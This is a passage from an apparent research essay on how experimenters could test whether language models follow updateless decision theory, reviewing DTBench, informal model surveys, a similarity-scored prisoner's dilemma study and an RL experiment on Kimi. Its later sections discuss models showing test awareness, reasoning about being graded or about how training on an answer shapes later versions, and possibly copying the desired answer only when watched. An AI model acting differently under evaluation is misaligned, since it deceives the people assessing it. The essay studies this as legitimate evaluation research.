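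Finally, an agent can report plans only for situations that it or the experimenter has thought of. *Embedded Agency* notes a similar limit on updateless theory, which makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. A guard can list his responses to ten lamp colours, but if he hasn't considered that the lamp might go out, the list will omit his response to that, even though he may have a definite one.

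## What do tests on language models show?

An experimenter can test what a language model, a program that produces text in response to text, does after each outcome of Omega's coin toss. The model's output depends on the text it receives, some random choices, and its *weights*, the numbers it acquired in training. The experimenter can save the weights and everything the model has read up to the toss, then continue one run with the news that the coin landed heads and another with the news that it landed tails. The experimenter can repeat each run a thousand times, and the model keeps no memory of earlier runs. Nobody can do this with a guard who has never thought about the lamp going out. He can't report what he would do then, and nobody can take him back to dusk and put the lamp out.

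A person can't take part in such an experiment, because they would remember their first answer to Omega when asked again. The strategy method has people give binding answers for both results beforehand, but that is a different decision from the one they would face after tails.

A model usually picks its words partly at random, so its entry for tails is the rate at which it pays. If it pays in 730 of 1,000 runs, the estimated rate is 73%, give or take about three percentage points. Seven payments in ten runs would fit any rate from about 40% to 89%.

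### How a test of Omega's offer would work

A model has no money of its own to lose, so the experimenter might have it manage real money for a charity. The experimenter could save money by having Omega ask for $1 on tails and offer $100 on heads, which keeps the original ratio.

The test also needs a predictor to play Omega. The easiest way is to run the model on the tails message beforehand and pay out on heads according to how often it agreed to pay. But the model might then be uncertain whether its present run is one of those that decide the reward, and this self-locating uncertainty gives even a causal agent a reason to pay. It would be better to train a separate program to forecast the model's answer from its answers to other questions. In the simulations that Aryal and colleagues ran, the predictor read the agent's probability of taking one box directly, but nobody can read that probability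 off a language model's weights. The forecasts needn't be very good, since the threshold of one percentage point still applies.

A payment alone wouldn't show that the model is updateless. A model may hand over a dollar to anyone who asks because it has learned to be helpful, or take one box because it has often read that answer. The experimenter needs comparison runs in which an updateless agent has no reason to make the sacrifice. The table gives the expected behaviour of three kinds of model, assuming that each is sure its run isn't used to make the forecast and, except when acting from habit, wants the most money for the charity.

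| Situation | Updateful model | Updateless model | Model acting from habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega asks after tails, and its reward on heads depends on a forecast | refuses | pays | pays |
| Omega asks after tails, and there is no reward on heads | refuses | refuses | pays |
| Full box, which a good predictor filled | takes both | takes one | takes one |
| Full box, which the experimenter filled after tossing a coin | takes both | takes both | takes one |

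In the transparent-box problem, the experimenter can show a full box to any model, even one that would take both. But if the accompanying text says that the predictor never errs, that text is false whenever a model sees a full box and takes both. The experimenter could avoid this by using a forecasting program with an error rate of 1%, which would fill the box for such a model about once in a hundred runs. In 10,000 runs, the experimenter could then observe about a hundred choices made in front of a full box without telling the model anything untrue.

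The experimenter should also check that the model understands and believes the rules. The experimenter can ask the model what each policy would earn, how reliable it thinks the predictor is, and whether it thinks its run could affect the forecast, using separate runs from the same saved point so that the questions don't influence the choice. After heads, the experimenter can ask what the model would have done after tails and compare the reply with what it does in the tails runs. Nobody can make that comparison with a person, so Siniscalchi's mechanism needs a bonus to encourage an honest report.

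As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a dedicated test of this kind, either for counterfactual mugging or for the transparent boxes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes putting something like the mugging to a model. The experimenter would tell the model that gradient descent, which adjusts the weights during training, will select only models whose answer to this question scores low on some measure U. But the selection happens after the answer, so a causal agent that wants high U in the long run may give a low-U answer now to survive selection. The answer therefore wouldn't distinguish that agent from an updateless one.

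### Opinions about Newcomb's problem

Most of the existing evidence comes from a set of multiple-choice questions, now called DTBench, that the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and his co-authors published in 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counts 537 questions in the set. Of these, 407 questions have correct answers, such as those about what causal decision theory recommends in a given case, and random guessing would get 40% of them right. The other 130 ask about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box.

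Recent models know the theory well. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the 407 questions right. Models that do better on these questions also tend to prefer the evidential answer to the causal one on the other 130. Oesterheld and colleagues found this pattern in 2024, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (which have the same weights but different safeguards) reproduces it with newer models. Both the score and the preference for evidential answers rise when a model does more computation before answering.

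The 130 questions measure stated opinion. The model gains and loses nothing by its answer, and no predictor acts on it.

Two informal surveys asked models about Newcomb's problem directly. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, from June 2025, asked nine models from about seven developers a single question, and all nine said they would take one box. One, from Mistral, first replied that it had no preferences and chose only when pressed. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one, and among specialists in decision theory the figures were 73% and 20%. The models can't simply have been repeating the more common view among philosophers, although their training data probably also included LessWrong, where taking one box is far more popular.

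One question in the 2025 survey is whether what a model says it would do would predict its actions. An agent that faces an unreliable predictor gains by praising one-boxing and then taking both boxes. False promises to Omega raise the same problem, and a single question with nothing at stake can't resolve it.

*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, from early 2026, put the question to seven newer models, which also all took one box. ("Thirder" refers to an answer to another puzzle, about an agent that loses its memory.) It then asked whether they would change their answer if the opaque box could hold only $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. DeepSeek and Kimi, two Chinese models, switched to taking both. DeepSeek assumed that the predictor was right 99% of the time and worked out the expected payoffs:

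- one box: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99
- both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01.

According to the survey, a model that switches wasn't reasoning from principle. Grok, a model from the company xAI, got the same two figures and still took one box, which the survey calls more principled. But an evidential or updateless agent that wants the most money should also take both boxes at these stakes, because taking one box is better only if the predictor's accuracy is above 2,001/2,002, or about 99.95%. DeepSeek's switch therefore fits all the main theories, given its assumption about the predictor. Grok's answer fits none of them unless Grok thought the predictor was more accurate than its own calculation assumed. An experimenter therefore has to find out what a model believes about the predictor before interpreting its choice.

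Most of the models also said they would smoke in the case where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* suggests that combining smoking with taking one box looks most like functional decision theory. This reading is reasonable, though many evidential decision theorists deny that their theory forbids smoking in a realistic version of the case.

Neither survey tests updatelessness. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box are hidden, so an evidential agent takes one box even though it fully updates on what it sees. Smoking in the smoking lesion problem doesn't distinguish updateless agents from updating ones either, since a causal agent that updates will also smoke.

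### The few questions that bear on updatelessness

DTBench includes a few cases in which an updateful evidential agent and an updateless one give different answers, such as counterfactual mugging, Parfit's hitchhiker and the blackmail letter that arrives only under certain conditions. It doesn't score these cases separately. Members of the DTBench team explained this in comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7. They tentatively plan to add more such questions so they can score updatelessness separately.

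They also looked at where Opus 4.7 departed from the evidential answer. They set aside 16 questions that measure other things as well. One of these asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that the system she is building will follow causal decision theory. Opus 4.7 said "no" in all four runs. This counts as the causal answer, but a model might say "no" because of its views on the duties of assistants. That left 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with evidential theory:

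| Type of question | Number |
|---|---|
| Evidential and updateless theories agree with each other | 13 |
| Updateful evidential theory differs from updateless theories | 2 |
| The question mentions evidential theory by name | 1 |
| Unclear | 1 |

Only two of the 17 departures could be signs of updatelessness. On the 13 questions in the top row, the model gave an answer that an updateless agent would also reject.

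Anthropic also read Claude Mythos 5's reasoning. In 102 transcripts, the model explicitly worked out what functional decision theory or a close relative would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that functional and evidential theory gave the same answer and causal theory gave a different one, and it always chose the shared answer. In the other 12, it concluded that functional theory agreed with causal theory but not with evidential theory, and it chose the answer shared by functional and causal theory ten times. Anthropic suggests that the model may be better described as leaning towards functional than towards evidential theory, but notes that no expert has labelled the questions with functional theory's answers.

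This pattern is hard to explain if the model simply follows causal or evidential theory. But Mythos 5 never concluded that functional theory disagreed with both of the others, since the 90 and the 12 account for all 102. Functional theory does disagree with both in counterfactual mugging, so the tally contains no choice of the kind that would best show updatelessness.

In one transcript, Mythos 5 considers the blackmail letter about a possible scandal. It compares the policies of paying and refusing, observes that a recipient disposed to refuse gets the letter only when there is a scandal, and refuses. An updateless agent would reason this way, and a causal agent would refuse too. However, the model also recognises the puzzle from Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory*, recalls that they favour refusing, and notes that "no" is the expected answer. We can't tell from the transcript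 whether it would have refused without that memory.

### Playing against a similar model

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the prisoner's dilemma against another agent instead of asking them for an opinion. Each model first read a score, from 0% to 100%, for how similar the two agents were. The researchers sampled each decision ten times.

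A simple calculation shows why the score might matter. Suppose that two cooperators get 1 point each, two defectors get nothing, and a lone defector gets 2 points while the lone cooperator loses 1. A model expects both players to defect, and considers cooperating instead. Let *b* be the probability that the other player would make the same switch. Cooperating is then worth

*b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × (−1) = 2*b* − 1,

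which is more than nothing when *b* is above one half. Kundu and colleagues build an equilibrium concept on this idea. In their prisoner's dilemma too, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium when the similarity is above one half. A causal agent rejects the calculation and defects at every score, because its own switch wouldn't cause the other player's.

When the instructions said nothing about similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected nearly every time. When they gave a similarity score, six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in seven of ten runs, and never at 100%. GPT-4o mixed the two actions throughout.

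In their written reasoning, the models usually mentioned their own payoff and seldom the total for both players. At high scores, they often argued that similar agents would reach the same decision. Most of the cooperation therefore probably came from this kind of reasoning rather than from generosity. But many models were also rather uncritical of the score. When the models were told that it came from comparing random dice rolls or coin tosses, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 treated it as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%.

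These are choices for points in a described game, which is closer to action than an opinion about Newcomb's problem. Still, the points existed only in the text and the model's calculations, and the runs didn't change its weights. The experiment distinguishes causal agents from those that take correlation into account. It doesn't test updatelessness, because the player never has to choose after learning which branch it is in, with a payoff that depends on what it would have done in another.

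### When the reward changes the model

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment in which the points did have consequences. It used reinforcement learning (RL) to train Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against a copy with the same weights and instructions. The payoffs were those in the calculation above. At each training step, the model answered each of 32 versions of the dilemma 16 times, and each answer's score was the average number of points it would get against the other 15. Training then made answers more likely if they scored above average and less likely if they scored below.

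Suppose 12 of the 16 answers cooperate. A cooperating answer meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, and scores (11 − 4)/15, or about 0.47. A defecting answer meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, and scores 24/15 = 1.6. Defection scores above the average of 0.75, so training makes it more common. The same happens with any mixture. Yet each answer would score 1 if all 16 cooperated and 0 if all defected. Training stopped after 70 steps, when the model's behaviour had settled.

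The training also changed the opinions Kimi expressed. In 1,000 samples, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On the 130 attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers went from agreeing only with evidential theory to agreeing only with causal theory, and two went the other way.

Of the language-model experiments discussed here, this one comes closest to incentivised action, because the reward changed what the model did later. But the model received no reward for the opinions measured afterwards. The experiment also doesn't test updatelessness, because being updateless makes no difference to how an agent plays against its copy. It was deliberately simple, and its write-up doesn't estimate how much ordinary training would shift a model's views.

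The same training method would probably teach a model to refuse to pay Omega, just as a value-based learner that keeps exploring can't settle on paying. If training compares 16 answers to Omega's request for payment after tails, refusals always score higher than agreements to pay, and the reward on heads goes to runs where the model makes no choice.

Training also connects runs that share no memory. If a model's answers feed into training, today's answer affects how tomorrow's model responds, so repeated requests to pay are not independent trials, even if the experimenter resets the model after each one. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes reasoned about being graded, and a model that does this could also consider how training on its current answer will shape later versions.

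A model that reasons in this way could pay Omega without being updateless. If it expects training to make its present answer more common, it can expect that paying today will help later versions collect the reward after heads. A causal agent that cares about those later versions then has the same reason to pay as it would if Omega kept a record. The experimenter can remove the link between today's answer and later versions by leaving the weights unchanged, but the model must also believe that they will stay unchanged for this reason to disappear.

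### A described coin and a real one

An experimenter who sends a model the tails message learns how the model responds to that message. Its response to a real Omega is a separate entry in its policy, because a real Omega would presumably arrive with other evidence, such as a bank record or an email from a known address. The model may well have a definite response to each input, but an observer who wants to infer one from the other has to assume that the differences don't affect the choice, much as someone watching the guard assumes that he treats two shades of green alike.

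Small changes in wording often affect the choice. After its training, Kimi answered "yes" in 18 of 20 runs when asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, it answered "yes" in none of 20 runs, although LessWrong usually recommends cooperating. Before training, Kimi never answered "yes" to either question. An experimenter who used only the LessWrong wording would have concluded that training had no effect.

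Kundu and colleagues found that some models cooperated less when the instructions described how different the players were rather than how similar. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped defecting at the highest scores once the instructions said which set of questions the score came from. Some models cooperated even when the instructions said that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. In the survey from early 2026, Qwen3-Max declined to answer some questions because they asked for its "personal" view. Each model was also asked several questions in the same conversation, so earlier answers could influence later ones.

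An experimenter can deal with some of this by wording Omega's request in many ways and running each version from a fresh start. If the model pays at about the same rate in all of them, it will probably pay at about that rate in similar, untested versions. If the rate is 5% in some versions and 95% in others, an average of 50% reflects the experimenter's choice of wordings more than the model's behaviour.

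Rewording the prompt won't help if the model recognises every version as a test. Anthropic found significant rates of test awareness in Mythos 5, though the model didn't always express it, and says this awareness may partly explain why the model refused the blackmailer.

A model that suspects it is being tested may still answer as it otherwise would, but it may also expect its answer to affect how much people trust it or which model they release. An updateful model can then pay on tails because it has something to gain in the branch it is in. The comparison runs in the table would identify a model that pays whenever someone is watching, but not one that works out what an updateless agent should do in each case and copies it during the test.

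Hiding the test in ordinary work would make it harder to recognise. Suppose a model buys supplies for a company, and a vendor ships goods on credit only if its software forecasts that the buyer will pay after delivery. The vendor has no way to collect the debt. This has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, and the experimenter can copy the model just after delivery and see whether it pays. Many models would probably pay because they have learned to honour debts, so this test also needs a comparison, such as a second vendor that ships to everyone without making a forecast. Suppose the model's only goal is to save the company money, and it expects no later dealings with either vendor. An updateless model should then pay the first vendor but not the second, while an updateful causal agent should pay neither.
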